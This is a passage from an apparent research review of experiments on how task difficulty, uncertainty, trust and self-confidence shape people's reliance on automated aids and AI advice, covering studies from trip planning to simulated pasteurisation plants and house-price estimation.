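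The researchers also found that people relied on the AI less appropriately when the trip was uncertain, meaning that they were worse at accepting its good suggestions and rejecting its bad ones. They describe this mainly as over-reliance, but the accuracy figures suggest a more mixed picture. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 67% of trips, compared with the 72% that people achieved on immediate trips and the 60% they achieved on future ones. On the future, uncertain trips, people would therefore have done better by following the AI more often, even though they sometimes followed it when it was wrong. Each person received only one bad suggestion, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how well anyone could spot one.

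The effect of uncertainty on appropriate reliance depended on the task's complexity. When the trip was uncertain, people who had first disagreed with the AI gave fewer correct final answers with four or eight features, but more with twelve. Salimzadeh and colleagues suggest that participants thought the uncertain twelve-feature task was more than they could handle, so they deferred to the AI, which was usually right.

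Participants rated their trust in the AI in a questionnaire afterwards, and their ratings did not differ with complexity or uncertainty. So the extra switching probably did not come from a higher opinion of the AI. The researchers attribute it to lower self-confidence, which would fit these results, but they did not measure self-confidence.

The AI's constant accuracy also limits how far the result applies to real forecasts. A real route planner would probably be less accurate for a trip in two weeks than for one starting now, and its user might well expect that. In Dietvorst and Bharti's forecasting experiments, the algorithm did make larger errors as outcomes became less predictable, and people used it less.

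In a follow-up study, *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024), 256 participants made decisions in pairs with an AI's assistance. High complexity and high uncertainty lowered the pairs' accuracy and increased their disagreement with the AI. This fits the lower agreement among individuals planning future trips. It could also mean that unsure people need the AI less when they have a partner to consult.

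### Harder questions and advice from algorithms

People take more advice of any kind when a question is hard. Gino and Moore reported this in *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice* (2007), before most research on algorithms as advisers. For automation, the question is whether difficulty makes people turn to machines in particular.

Three online experiments from the University of Georgia, with about 1,500 participants in all, compared how people use advice from an algorithm and advice from other people. Participants estimated the number of people in a photograph of a crowd of up to 5,000, saw a piece of advice, and estimated again. Each easy photograph was an enlarged quarter of a hard one, so the two kinds differed mainly in the number of people to count. The same advice was labeled either as the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or as the average guess of 5,000 other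 people.

The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and then answers 250 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

In the first experiment, participants were less confident about the hard photographs and put about 0.15 more weight on advice about them, whichever label it had. Labelling the advice as algorithmic increased its weight by 0.036 more on hard photographs than on easy ones. This difference was 0.038 in the second experiment and 0.037 in the third. The results are impressively consistent, but most of the increase on hard photographs applied to advice in general, not just to advice from algorithms.

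In the first two experiments the advice was always correct. In the third, half of it was 100% too high. Participants gave the bad advice less weight, and penalized the algorithm for it slightly more than they penalized the crowd. But they seem to have told good advice from bad only on the easy photographs, since the fitted effects of quality and difficulty roughly cancel out on the hard ones. The trip-planning participants had a similar problem. People who cannot work out an answer themselves are more likely to want help, but they have little to check a machine's answer against, so it is harder for them to notice when it is wrong.

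Other experiments with algorithmic advice have produced different results. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), found that difficulty did not affect people's preference for an algorithm's advice. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020), found that people relied on algorithms less as the task became harder. Their participants made forecasts, as Dietvorst's did, whereas the number of people in a photograph is already fixed. People might reasonably believe that a machine can count a dense crowd, but fewer would believe that it can predict the future.

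Counting a crowd is also a weak test of uncertainty. Some of the 5,000 faces may be too small or hidden to make out, which is evidence uncertainty, but the main obstacle is that counting them is tedious. Participants were paid $1.50 for the whole session, so they had good reason to accept a number from anyone who seemed to have counted.

### Aids that are always on

Human factors researchers have found a similar tendency in overloaded people who work with a permanent aid. Biros, Daly and Gunsch found in *The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection* (2004) that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher.

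Daly (2002) had studied the same question two years earlier in a master's thesis supervised by Biros, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*. Participants did a simulated military command task in which the information might be unreliable, and Daly varied their trust in the automation and their workload. People who trusted the automation more used it more, but this relationship was weaker under high load. This may be because overloaded people keep using automation they distrust, but the relationship would also be weaker if overloaded people who trusted the automation used it less.

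In *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use for Younger and Older Adults* (2011), McBride, Rogers and Fisk gave people an aid that was right 70% of the time and a second task with three levels of workload. Younger adults acted on the aid's alerts, including false ones, more often under high workload. Older adults followed the aid at a fairly high rate regardless of workload.

The effect of extra work also depends on the kind of work. In an experiment on distraction, most types of second task made people comply with an aid more, but a spoken verbal task made them comply less. Reliance on the aid also varied with the type of second task, much as trust did. A distraction might leave people too little attention for the main task, or it might make the aid's output harder to take in.

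These studies varied workload rather than uncertainty. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) did vary uncertainty, but about the machine. Some participants had an aid prone to false alarms, and others had one prone to misses. False alarms made people slower to trust the aid both when it gave an alert and when it didn't, while misses mainly damaged their trust in it when it gave no alert. Doubt about the machine thus reduced use, as the screener's calculation would predict. If an unclear situation makes people doubt both the machine and themselves, they might use the machine more or less.

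### Confidence, and the step from advice to control

The proposed mechanism requires confidence in one's own answer to fall more than confidence in the machine's as a task becomes uncertain. The crowd-counting experiments support the idea that people become less confident in their own answers, since participants' average confidence was a little over half a point lower on the hard photographs, on a four-point scale. Lower confidence probably doesn't account for the whole effect, because people still gave more weight to advice on hard photographs after the researchers controlled for confidence, accuracy and several other differences. A desire to save effort may explain some of the rest.

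The trip-planning result bears on the second requirement, since people's trust in the AI held steady while they became more willing to switch to its answer. Hard questions could plausibly lower people's confidence in themselves without lowering their confidence in the machine. People notice when they are struggling, because they hesitate and change their minds. But a machine usually answers hard questions as quickly as easy ones, so users can't tell from its behaviour that a question was hard unless it displays its confidence or they see its mistakes.

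If so, the effect should weaken once people see how the machine performs, as it did over the rounds of Altintas and colleagues' bread-shop experiment. The crowd-counting participants had no record of the machine's performance, and the trip planners made only three decisions. In both experiments, the uncertain task may therefore have lowered people's confidence in themselves but not yet in the machine.

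Most of this evidence also concerns advice that people could look at and then reject without penalty. An aviator who engages automatic tracking gives up the joystick for a time, has to watch for errors while doing other work, and may need a few seconds to take over again. Uncertainty could make a person want more information and also want to keep hold of the controls. It would then increase the use of a machine that highlights targets and reduce the use of one that steers.

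Studies in which people actually hand over work are less common, and some that let people switch automation on and off have found no effect of difficulty. Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021), in *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, came close to testing the question with C3Fire, a computer game about fighting forest fires. Twenty military officers each worked with a seemingly automated agent that was actually a person following a script. The agent became more capable in each of three rounds. The officers handed over significantly more tasks once they could bundle several into one message, but further improvements made no significant difference. Their reported workload stayed about the same.

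Brown and colleagues also set out to study task difficulty, but the conditions they compared differed in the agent's capability and in whether participants received cues. The officers also went through the levels in a fixed order, so practice may have contributed to the increase. Their experiment adds a practical influence that advice studies leave out. An officer may want help with a spreading fire but still keep a task because explaining it to the agent would take as long as doing it.

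## The view that trust and self-confidence decide, not the task

Another explanation is that a more difficult or uncertain task changes people's use of automation only by changing what they believe about the machine or themselves. The people who planned trips and counted crowds in the advice experiments fit this view if they turned to the machine because they doubted their own answers.

### Trust minus self-confidence

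Lee and Moray proposed the underlying rule in 1992 and developed it in 1994. People use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the work by hand, and otherwise they work by hand. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, wrote it as a formula:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

They added inertia to trust and self-confidence, so each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the person's current belief about how well the machine performs (for trust) or how well they perform themselves (for self-confidence). They also added a threshold. People switch the automation on when their preference for it rises above the threshold, and off when that preference falls the same distance below zero. Between those points, they leave the automation on or off as it was.

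The table applies the rule to an aviator tracking a target, using invented ratings between 0 and 1 and the threshold of 0.27 that Gao and Lee used in their simulations.

| Situation | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | What the aviator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | Stays with the current mode |
| Haze; doubts own eyes | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 | Uses the automation |
| Haze; doubts the machine's cameras | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | Tracks by hand |
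| Haze; doubts both equally | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Stays with the current mode |

The same haze can therefore raise people's use of automation, lower it or leave it unchanged. This could explain why experiments disagree, but it also lets anyone explain any result afterwards by supposing that trust or self-confidence changed. Researchers can test the rule only if they measure both. Under a strict version of the rule, task difficulty should make no further difference to use among people with equal trust and equal self-confidence.

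### The pasteurisation plant

The rule came from experiments with a simulated plant for pasteurising juice. Gao and Lee describe a later version, Pasteurizer II. Operators could leave the plant in automatic mode or control the heater and the rates of the juice and steam pumps by hand. They tried to produce as much as possible without burning the juice or having to recycle it. The plant responded to their actions with a delay, as real plants do.

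*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated plant. In the first, faults affected operators' trust gradually over several trials. In the second, Lee modelled each operator's use of three automatic controllers over time, and trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation. In the third, the same pattern appeared with different faults, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it.

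Trust and self-confidence don't account for all of those high percentages. According to Gao and Lee, the model also included each operator's previous use of the automation. Someone who ran the plant automatically in one trial will often do so in the next, so past use can predict later use well without explaining why the person started.

Gao and Lee tested their own version against data from 24 people who ran Pasteurizer II in four-minute trials. In some trials, faults of increasing size affected either the automatic or the manual controls. As faults in the automation grew, more operators switched to manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the four experimental conditions, but Gao and Lee had chosen some of its settings to fit the same data. The fit depended on the threshold. Most people spent either all or none of a trial in automatic mode, and with the threshold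 set to zero, the model accounted for only 6% of the variation in the condition that Gao and Lee used to illustrate the settings.

A fault in the plant's manual controls made the task harder to do by hand, but operators could notice this only if they left automatic mode. In the condition for which Gao and Lee plot the ratings, self-confidence fell only slightly when such faults occurred.

These experiments are good evidence that people's use of automation depends on their experience with it. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the task, because they varied how well each set of controls worked, not how difficult or unpredictable the process was.

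### Early studies that found no effect of difficulty

Riley's work is the usual source for the claim that task difficulty does not affect whether people use automation. *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation* (Riley, 1995) considers how pilots make that decision and what influences them. According to Patton, Riley's experiments found that people did not use discretionary automation more when the task was harder, and that those who performed worse by hand did not use it more than others. Their self-confidence did affect use, but it poorly predicted how well they could do the task.

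Riley also found that people struggled to know when to use automation if its state was unclear, such as when they could not tell whether it had failed. This machine uncertainty could lead someone to use automation too much or too little. Patton does not report that Riley found lower use when the task itself was uncertain, so these experiments are evidence that difficulty has no effect on use, not that people return to manual control when they are unsure.

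Even the evidence of no effect is limited. Patton points out that Riley changed many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. A study by Harris and colleagues, also from 1995, found no effect of difficulty, but with ten participants it could have detected only a very large one. In a later study of route planning, De Vries and colleagues found that people who did badly by hand were no more likely to use the aid, though people used it more when it was more reliable.

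### Loading trucks

Patton ran three larger experiments to test whether difficulty really has no effect. For the first, Patton recruited 155 undergraduates to work in a simulated warehouse. On one half of the screen, a truck filled with packages over 19 to 29 seconds, and participants then had three seconds to click a button to dispatch it. An automated aid could show the word "DISPATCH" in large red letters when the truck was full. It erred on two of 15 trucks, missing one and announcing another too early. On the other half of the screen, participants had four seconds to match a four-letter package code with one of four options. Patton made this task harder by using letters that look alike, such as O, Q and C.

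After trying each difficulty level with and without the aid, participants chose whether to turn it on for another whole block. In the hard condition 60% turned it on, compared with 55% in the easy condition, a difference that could be due to chance. Performance was worse in the hard condition, with correct matches falling from 93% to 81% and correctly dispatched trucks from 63% to 57%. But participants' confidence in dispatching trucks by hand differed by only 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and their trust in the aid by 0.14, and both differences could also be due to chance.

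This fits the rule, since neither belief changed much and neither did use. But it is a weak test. Patton varied the difficulty of the matching task, which had no automation, so participants may have seen no connection between the confusing letters and the truck aid. A sample of this size could also easily miss a real difference of five percentage points.

Comparing users with non-users gives the rule more support. People who declined the aid both times trusted it less than the others did. Self-confidence was highest among those who never used the aid, lower among those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it twice. Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after the choice to avoid influencing it, so the direction of the effect is unclear. People may feel more confident because they have just finished a block by hand.

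One result doesn't fit the rule. Of the participants who first practised by hand and then with the aid, 65% chose the aid, compared with 51% of those who practised in the opposite order. Yet the average gap between self-confidence and trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 1.00 and 1.03 points, so something else must have changed their choices. Patton suggests that people who had already struggled without the aid noticed its benefit more easily.

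### Finding the hostile ship

The second experiment varied the difficulty of the task that the aid helped with. Patton recruited 51 people online, who each steered a ship on a screen with 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships. One of these was hostile and either chased the participant's ship or copied its movements. The rest patrolled in rectangles or headed for the participant's starting point. After 6 to 35 moves, participants had to say which ship was hostile and what it was doing. The aid outlined suspicious ships in yellow or red, depending on its confidence level.

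Participants did 16 trials by hand and 16 with the aid. In the last eight trials the aid was off unless they turned it on.

| Ships | Chose the aid | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 36% | 54% |
| 10 | 55% | 28% | 39% |
| 15 | 59% | 26% | 43% |
| 20 | 63% | 16% | 35% |

Average use was about 57%. (Patton also reports an overall figure of 67%, but that cannot be the average of four numbers all below 64%.) Taken together, the differences between the four levels could be due to chance. Patton then compared only the extremes, 52% and 63%, and found a statistically significant difference (p = .03). But that was one of six possible comparisons and followed an inconclusive overall test, so it is only weak evidence that difficulty raises use.

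How well people did without the aid was unrelated to how often they chose it (r = .007), so those who most needed help were no more likely to take it. Trust minus self-confidence predicted use somewhat better (r = .27), but the correlation just missed statistical significance. Contrary to the rule, some people with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid.

### Changing the task and measuring the beliefs

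In the third experiment, Patton tried to change how difficult the task seemed without changing the task. The 90 people recruited played the same game with 15 ships, but half had just played with two ships and the other half with 28. Patton expected 15 ships to seem harder after two than after 28, but the average difficulty ratings were 3.97 out of five after two and 4.15 after 28. This difference was in the opposite direction to the one expected and could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether perceived difficulty alone would change people's use of automation.

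It still produced the best available test of the rule, because this time Patton measured trust and self-confidence at different levels of difficulty.

| Average | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty (out of 5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Self-confidence (out of 5) | 3.31 | 2.37 | 2.17 |

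Use of the automation rose by 33 percentage points between two and 15 ships, much more than in the second experiment. The range of difficulty was wider, and participants played five trials in a row with the same number of ships, which probably made the change easier to notice. Between two and 15 ships, trust hardly changed, while self-confidence fell by almost one point. Between 15 and 28 ships, self-confidence and use both changed little. On average, then, use was closely tied to self-confidence.

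Under the strict version of the rule, the number of ships should also make no difference once trust and self-confidence are taken into account. Patton's results contradict this. Patton fitted a statistical model that used trust, self-confidence, perceived workload, perceived difficulty and the number of ships to predict whether people chose the aid. Only self-confidence and the number of ships were significant predictors. Each extra ship multiplied the odds of choosing the aid by about 1.06 (e^0.06), and each one-point drop in self-confidence multiplied them by about 1.57 (e^0.45).

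A rough calculation separates the effects of ship numbers and self-confidence. At two ships, people chose the aid 45% of the time, which is odds of 0.82 to 1. Adding 13 ships multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise use to 64% if self-confidence stayed the same. The actual fall in self-confidence multiplies them by another 1.5, which brings use to 73%, fairly close to the observed 78%. In this model, most of the increase came directly from the number of ships rather than from the reported loss of confidence.

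The rule could still hold if the ratings were poor measures. Patton measured self-confidence with a single question, and if that measure was imprecise, part of the effect of self-confidence would appear to come from the number of ships. Even so, the evidence does not support the claim that the task matters *only* through these beliefs. It also shows little about uncertainty, because extra ships made the task harder by giving people more to watch, and the effect of any added doubt about which ship was hostile can't be separated from the effect of that difficulty.

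Perceived difficulty did not explain use of the aid any better. When Patton averaged across all participants, perceived difficulty and use rose together, but people who found the task harder were no more likely than others to choose the aid (r = −.009).

### How overconfidence leads to under-use

If people decide by comparing trust with self-confidence, errors in either will lead to the wrong choice. People often overestimate themselves, especially on hard tasks. Patton cites a study by Horrey and colleagues in which drivers rated driving with a second task as no harder than driving without one, although they drove significantly worse with it.

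Suppose a person knows that they get 80% of easy cases right and that a machine gets 85% right, so they use the machine. On hard cases, the machine gets 70% right and the person gets 55% right. The person judges the machine's accuracy correctly but believes their own is 75%, so they switch the machine off. They stop using it even though its lead has grown from five percentage points to fifteen, because they overestimate their own accuracy and not because they dislike or distrust the machine.

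This is a different error from the one in the forecasting experiments, where many people chose their own predictions even though they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, a review of the research, distinguishes these two errors as an "appraisal error", in which an operator misjudges how good the manual or automated option is, and an "action error", in which the operator knowingly picks the option with the lower expected outcome. (Operators may also fail to realise that they have a choice.) Accurate feedback could correct an appraisal error, but it would not sway someone who already knows that the machine is better.

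*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied overconfidence in 249 people who answered logic questions with advice from an AI. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than others did, and too little for the best results. Some participants then took a tutorial that gave them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Afterwards, they estimated their own performance more accurately. Those who had overestimated themselves also relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

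The tutorial had the reverse effect on people who had underestimated themselves. Once they learned how well they were doing, they relied on the AI less appropriately and performed significantly worse. This happened, He and colleagues suspect, because they came to feel superior to the AI. Changing people's opinion of themselves thus seems to change their reliance, as the rule predicts. But the tutorial also revealed that the AI could be wrong, so part of the effect may have come from lower trust in it.

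People may also misjudge how hard the task is. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025), a conference paper, starts from earlier suggestions that they do, and from the observation that people often make poor choices about when to engage automation. This explanation is plausible, but people's difficulty ratings did not predict their choices in Patton's third experiment.

### Beliefs about a machine change slowly

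Trust can be as inaccurate as self-confidence, particularly when the same machine does several kinds of work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to have a fixed accuracy on each task. On every trial, participants either accepted the AI's answer or acted independently, and the researchers tracked how accurate participants believed the AI to be.

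They compared those beliefs with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a belief given new evidence. When each of a machine's answers is either right or wrong, the calculation can treat a person's starting belief as a set of imagined past answers. Suppose someone starts out believing that an AI is right half the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get five out of ten answers right. They then watch it get nine out of ten right. Counting real and imagined answers together, it has been right 14 times out of 20, so they should now believe it is right 70% of the time.

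Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. The person in the example would therefore move to 60%. If they thought they were right 65% of the time themselves, they would keep working by hand even though the evidence already favoured the AI. Slow revision can also cause over-use, because someone who starts with too high an opinion of a machine will keep using it for a while after its mistakes should have made them stop.

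People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. When a participant finished a task believing that the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate, they began the next task expecting it to be three to four points more accurate. This could hide the effect of a change in the task. A pilot who flies from clear air into haze may still judge the automation by its record in clear air, and so keep using or avoiding it for reasons that no longer apply. However, Biswas and colleagues changed the kind of task, not its uncertainty, so their experiment does not show this directly.

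Participants' decisions depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was, and much less on their self-confidence. The paper is inconsistent about whether self-confidence had any separate effect. According to the abstract, confident people relied on the AI less even when their beliefs about it were the same, but according to the introduction, self-confidence no longer predicted their decisions.

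Either way, this differs from Patton's third experiment, where self-confidence mattered more than trust. The designs may explain the difference. Biswas and colleagues gave the AI a different accuracy on each task, which gave people reason to revise their trust in it. Patton's participants used one aid while their own task became much harder, so they had more reason to revise their confidence in themselves. If this is right, neither trust nor self-confidence is more important in general, and whichever varies more in a given situation will appear to matter more.

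### The weak link between trust and use

People who trust automation more use it only slightly more. Patton collected correlations between trust and use from published studies and found an average of about .15 (Patton's dissertation also lists it as .13 and .11). At .15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in use. The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71.

Most of these studies concerned aids that were always on. Only six of the correlations came from studies that measured use itself, and those studies are too small and their results too varied to average usefully. Two of the six come from Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, which found correlations between trust and use of −.16 and .71, each in a group of six people. It also found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they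 thought the automation was.

Under the rule, self-confidence matters as well as trust, but that does not fully explain why trust was so weakly linked to use. In Patton's second experiment, trust correlated at .48 with trust minus self-confidence. If that difference alone decided how often people used the aid, trust should have correlated with use at roughly .48 too. The actual correlation was .25, and in the third experiment it was .12.

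The difference between trust and self-confidence correlated more strongly with use (.27 and .32 in the two experiments), but even the higher figure accounts for only about 10% of the variation in use. Self-confidence alone correlated almost as strongly in the third experiment (−.28). Subtracting one rating from the other combines the errors in both, so the true relationship is probably stronger. If half the variation in the difference were measurement error, the true correlation would be about .45, which would still leave 80% of the variation in use unexplained.

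Lee and Moray's own data suggest that the rule may describe changes within one person better than differences between people. In Patton's table, the three correlations between trust and use from their 1992 study of 18 operators are all slightly negative, so operators who trusted the automation more did not tend to use it more. Yet Lee's model of each operator over time, which allowed for individual biases, fitted well. An operator who generally prefers manual control may still use automation more when they trust it more.

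In the Army simulator, Ranes and colleagues found that neither experienced aviators' general willingness to trust automation nor their trust after each session predicted how long they used it. Raising the automation's reliability from 70% to 90% made no detectable difference to usage time either. With only 17 aviators, the study could not have detected a correlation as small as .15, which would take about 350 people, but its results make a strong link between trust and use unlikely.

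The aviators' task mattered much more. Without being prompted, they switched on the automation for resource management in 59 of 68 cases and for tracking in 51 of 68, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. Ranes and colleagues suggest that people are more inclined to hand over tasks that need continuous attention. The aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was higher.

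This counts against the view that the task does not matter, but does not disprove it. The researchers did not measure self-confidence, and the aviators may have felt less confident at tracking than at communications. The trust questionnaire also covered the automation as a whole, so it could not show whether the aviators trusted it more with some tasks than with others.

### People who never switch

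Patton cites research by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which operators who could choose among several levels of automation tended to settle on one. Parasuraman and Riley warned that large differences between individuals make automation use hard to predict.

The threshold in Gao and Lee's model explains some of this behaviour. A person whose trust and self-confidence are nearly equal has little reason to change from whatever they started with. Operators can see how well some automation, such as a radar display, performs even when they ignore it, but they learn about other automation only by using it. In the model, their belief about this second kind drifts back towards their first impression while it is off. Someone who begins with a low opinion of it may therefore avoid it and never learn that it is good or has improved.

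Lack of experience can't be the explanation in Patton's experiments, because everyone had to use the aid before choosing. In the ship experiments, participants also learned after each trial whether they had been right. Some still left the aid off even though they did very poorly without it. They may not have compared their scores with and without the aid, or they may have preferred to do the task themselves, a preference that ratings of trust and self-confidence would not reveal.

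The effort of choosing may also keep people from switching. Harris and colleagues trained some participants for seven hours before letting them choose among levels of automation, and these participants changed levels more often than people who were new to the task. Patton thinks this is partly because switching had become mentally easier for them.

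## Which kind of uncertainty lowers use

The experiments suggesting that uncertainty lowers automation use changed different things from those suggesting that it raises use. Dietvorst and Bharti made outcomes harder to predict, which increased both the algorithm's errors and people's. Salimzadeh and colleagues' trip-planning experiment gave people vaguer information but kept the AI's accuracy the same. The selective access experiment varied the clarity of the stimulus separately from the quality of the aid. The same person could therefore rely less on automation under uncertainty in the first experiment and more in the other two without being inconsistent.

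Part of the disagreement is real, though, because people have responded to outcome uncertainty with both more use and less. They took more of the machine's advice when the uncertainty was about traffic two weeks away, and they did the same, but only at first, when demand was random in Altintas and colleagues' bread shop. Outcome and evidence uncertainty also tend to come with doubt about the machine, so it helps to look first at experiments that changed only that doubt.

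### Doubt about the machine

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 undergraduates chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An automated recommender named one of the two and was right 75% of the time. After every mission, participants learned whether they and the recommender had each been right. For 67 of them, the recommender also marked its advice as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Their training explained that these meant 90% and 60% sure.

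Participants used the markings. When the recommender was only somewhat confident, they accepted good advice less often and rejected bad advice more often. They also took longer and reported a higher workload. But the group with markings did no better overall than the group without them, and its ratings of trust in the recommender were no different.

People can use such information and gain almost nothing, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the markings lead someone to accept highly confident advice five percentage points more often and somewhat confident advice five points less often, without getting any better at spotting which advice is wrong. In 100 missions, half at each level of confidence, the first change adds two correct choices. The second loses half a correct choice, because advice that is 60% likely to be right is still right more often than not. The net gain is 1.5 correct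 choices per 100 missions, which is probably too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

Rejecting low-confidence advice works better when that advice is usually wrong. The same paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft and an aid displayed its current confidence. Many pilots reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice. That advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it helped them on average, although they also rejected some correct advice.

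Confidence information can also improve accuracy. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in pictures, choosing from six labels. On their own, people were right 36% of the time. After seeing the AI's ranking of the labels, they were right 52% of the time, or 57% if they also saw the AI's probability for each label. Always choosing the AI's top label would have been right 59% of the time. These participants had much more to gain from the AI than the vehicle operators did, and the probabilities may have helped by persuading them to follow the AI when its confidence was high.

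How the uncertainty is displayed also matters. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people matched customers' emails to ready-made replies that an AI had ranked. Half saw the AI's certainty as decimals and half as traffic lights. On one email, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both got a yellow light. 45 of the 51 people with traffic lights chose correctly, compared with 35 of the 53 with numbers. On another email, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, shown as yellow and red, and the people with numbers did better (51 of 53, against 43 of 51). The emails differed in difficulty, so the display may not explain all of this. Still, showing colours instead of probabilities may change how much doubt users feel.

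All of these aids were static. *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) comes closer to discretionary automation. Its 45 participants worked in OpenMATB, a simulator with the same four jobs as the Army's. They went through five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, in six-minute scenarios. The tracking automation was reliable 50%, 70% or 99% of the time, depending on the group, and an on-screen signal showed when it had failed. After each scenario, participants said which level they would have switched to if they could.

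As expected, people tended to prefer lower levels of automation when reliability was low, but this is weak evidence about use because participants never changed the level themselves. Reliability had no detectable effect on use among the Army's aviators, who did switch automation on and off. The results may differ because the OpenMATB groups covered a wider range of reliability, and at 50% the failures would have been hard to overlook. People may also be more willing to say they would switch off an unreliable machine than to do it, particularly when they have three other tasks to do.

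### Randomness in the world and gaps in the machine's knowledge

AI researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a machine's predictions, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what the machine predicts. Two houses with the same floor area on the same street may sell for different prices, and more sales records would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the machine's lack of knowledge, as when a model trained on suburban houses must value a city penthouse. More examples of penthouses would reduce it.

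Aleatoric uncertainty is close to outcome uncertainty as this report uses the term, except that a further fact, such as the view from the windows, might remove some of it. Epistemic uncertainty is one source of machine uncertainty. The two should affect a sensible person differently. Suppose that someone and a model each estimate the typical price of a certain kind of house, with independent errors of about $30,000 and $15,000. The best way to combine the estimates gives the model a weight of

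30² ÷ (30² + 15²) = 0.8

If the model was trained on few such houses and its error grows to $30,000, its weight should fall to 0.5. But if individual sale prices vary more around the typical price, the weight should stay at 0.8, because the extra variation worsens both estimates equally.

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested how people respond to each kind of uncertainty. In the first of two experiments, 80 participants estimated the prices of 12 houses from four facts about each, saw an AI's price range, and could then revise their answers. The narrowest range extended 3% on either side of the AI's estimate, and the widest extended 90%. Half the participants learned that the uncertainty came from randomness in the data, and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone first had to pass a test on what their kind of uncertainty meant.

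People gave the AI less weight as its range widened. Among those whose first estimate fell outside the range, the fitted weight dropped from about 0.87 at the narrowest range to 0.57 at the widest when the uncertainty came from randomness, and from 0.86 to 0.42 when it came from missing knowledge. By the calculation above, the weight should drop more steeply for missing knowledge. It did, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance (p = .08).

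The second experiment had another 80 participants. Some saw only the AI's overall range, while others also saw separate ratings of the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". People gave the advice an average weight of 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. When both were very high, people ignored the advice completely in at least half of their answers. Again, the effects of the two kinds did not differ significantly at any level.

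Two features of the design complicate these results. A wide range is likely to include the participant's own first estimate, and people whose estimate was already inside the range gave the AI a weight of only about 0.3, however wide the range was. Some of the apparent distrust of uncertain advice may therefore come from people being satisfied with an estimate that fell within the AI's range. In the first experiment, Holstein and colleagues also moved the middle of each range away from the true price by three-quarters of the stated uncertainty. This made the AI's estimates worse when the range was wide, so people were often right to give them less weight. The researchers did not examine whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

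Even so, people seem to use the AI less because of randomness in the outcome itself. Participants knew nothing about a house beyond the four facts, so randomness in prices gave them no reason to prefer their own estimates. They may have used the AI less because only its estimate came with a warning. A participant who reads "$60,000 to $140,000" beside the AI's answer sees no range beside their own guess, though an accurate one might be even wider.

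In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 participants predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. People relied on the AI less when it reported either kind of uncertainty than when it reported none, and randomness in the data lowered reliance more than gaps in the AI's knowledge did. This is the reverse of the trend in Holstein and colleagues' first experiment and of what people should do according to the calculation, but it fits Dietvorst and Bharti's finding that people avoid even the best possible algorithm when outcomes are unpredictable. With one experiment pointing each way and a third finding no difference, the safest reading is that both kinds lower reliance on advice, and that nobody yet knows which lowers it more.

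Professionals may draw the distinction more sharply. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) reports a survey of clinicians about AI that prescribes medicines and refers uncertain cases to a clinician. About 60% said that a case of randomness and a case of missing knowledge needed fundamentally different kinds of review. In the case of randomness, 71% wanted the AI to summarise the competing options. Only 15% wanted it to make no recommendation, compared with 47% in the case of missing knowledge. The cases were imagined, but the preferences are sensible, because a summary of the options is useful when the AI has enough relevant data and the outcome is still open, and much less useful when it has data on few similar patients.

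### Showing uncertainty that is already there

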